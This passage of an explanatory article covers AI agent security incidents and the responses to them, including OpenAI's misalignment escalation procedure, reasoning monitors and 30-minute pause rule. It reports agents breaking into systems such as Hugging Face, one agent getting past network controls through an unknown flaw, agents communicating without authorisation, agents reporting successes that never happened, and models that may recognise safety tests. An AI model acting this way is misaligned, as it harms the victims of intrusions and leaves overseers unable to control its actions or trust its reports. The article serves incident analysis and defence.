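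The same post warns that an AI attacker can unintentionally fill the records with false evidence. An agent may act on a guess about a system that doesn't exist, or report a success that never happened, and an investigator who trusts these records will reconstruct an attack that didn't take place. The post therefore advises rebuilding from copies known to be clean rather than trying to work out a route that the agent may have imagined. This is sensible for a victim, which mainly needs safe systems, but it would be a mistake for the organisation that runs the agent to stop there, because the agent's false beliefs may be what made it act.

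OpenAI's new rules cover behaviour in more detail. The company is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will set out which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised communication between agents, which teams must take part, and who can pause a model or approve its return. Monitors that read the models' reasoning will alert staff, and if the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

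This reverses the burden of proof, since on June 27 the run continued by default. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute rule will also be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent, because each one that takes longer than that to resolve will interrupt an experiment.

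Anthropic has turned its own incidents into tests for new models. SC Media, a computer-security publication, describes one test in which an exercise is deliberately misconfigured so that the model can't finish it without doing harm on a simulated internet. This checks the model's behaviour, much as a security team checks that a repaired server works before putting it back into service. But models may recognise the test, so a good result is weaker evidence than a good result from a server check.

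The Cloud Security Alliance document does not settle who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a system, or when the period for disclosing the break-in begins. Ilia Kolochenko, a security entrepreneur and lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors have to open an investigation once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint. If that is right, a company may have to preserve its transcripts and models as court evidence, under stricter rules than it would choose for research.

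### How much ordinary precautions would have prevented

Many security professionals would say that this attention to motive is a distraction. All four of Anthropic's break-ins depended on a misconfigured internet connection. OpenAI had given the same login to many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The first way into Hugging Face was through passwords that its users had left in public. According to Tech Trenches, the company considered its weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could also have found them. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company concludes that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

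In SC Media, Ramy Rahman of the security firm ArmorCode advises organisations to stop relying on the model to limit itself and instead give it only the access it needs, divide up their networks and require a person's approval for risky steps. Unlike a behavioural investigation, these measures work whatever the cause turns out to be, and they are much quicker. Anthropic could fix its internet settings as soon as it found the error, but it still can't say for certain where the models' biased reasoning came from.

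The argument is strongest for tests, where isolation has few drawbacks, and weaker as a general answer. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one of its agents, but that agent got round them through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI still considers basic precautions vital, but warns in its report against assuming that any single control is fully reliable. In AISI's exercise with Mythos 5, the internet access was deliberate. Many agents are useful only because they can change files, use passwords and reach the network, so their owners can limit the damage but can't isolate them completely.

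Organisations can both isolate a system and investigate its behaviour. Isolation should come first, since it protects everyone within hours and doesn't depend on understanding the behaviour. In July, OpenAI could also have kept its agents from returning to the same tasks until somebody had read the agents' messages to one another, which would have caused a short delay.
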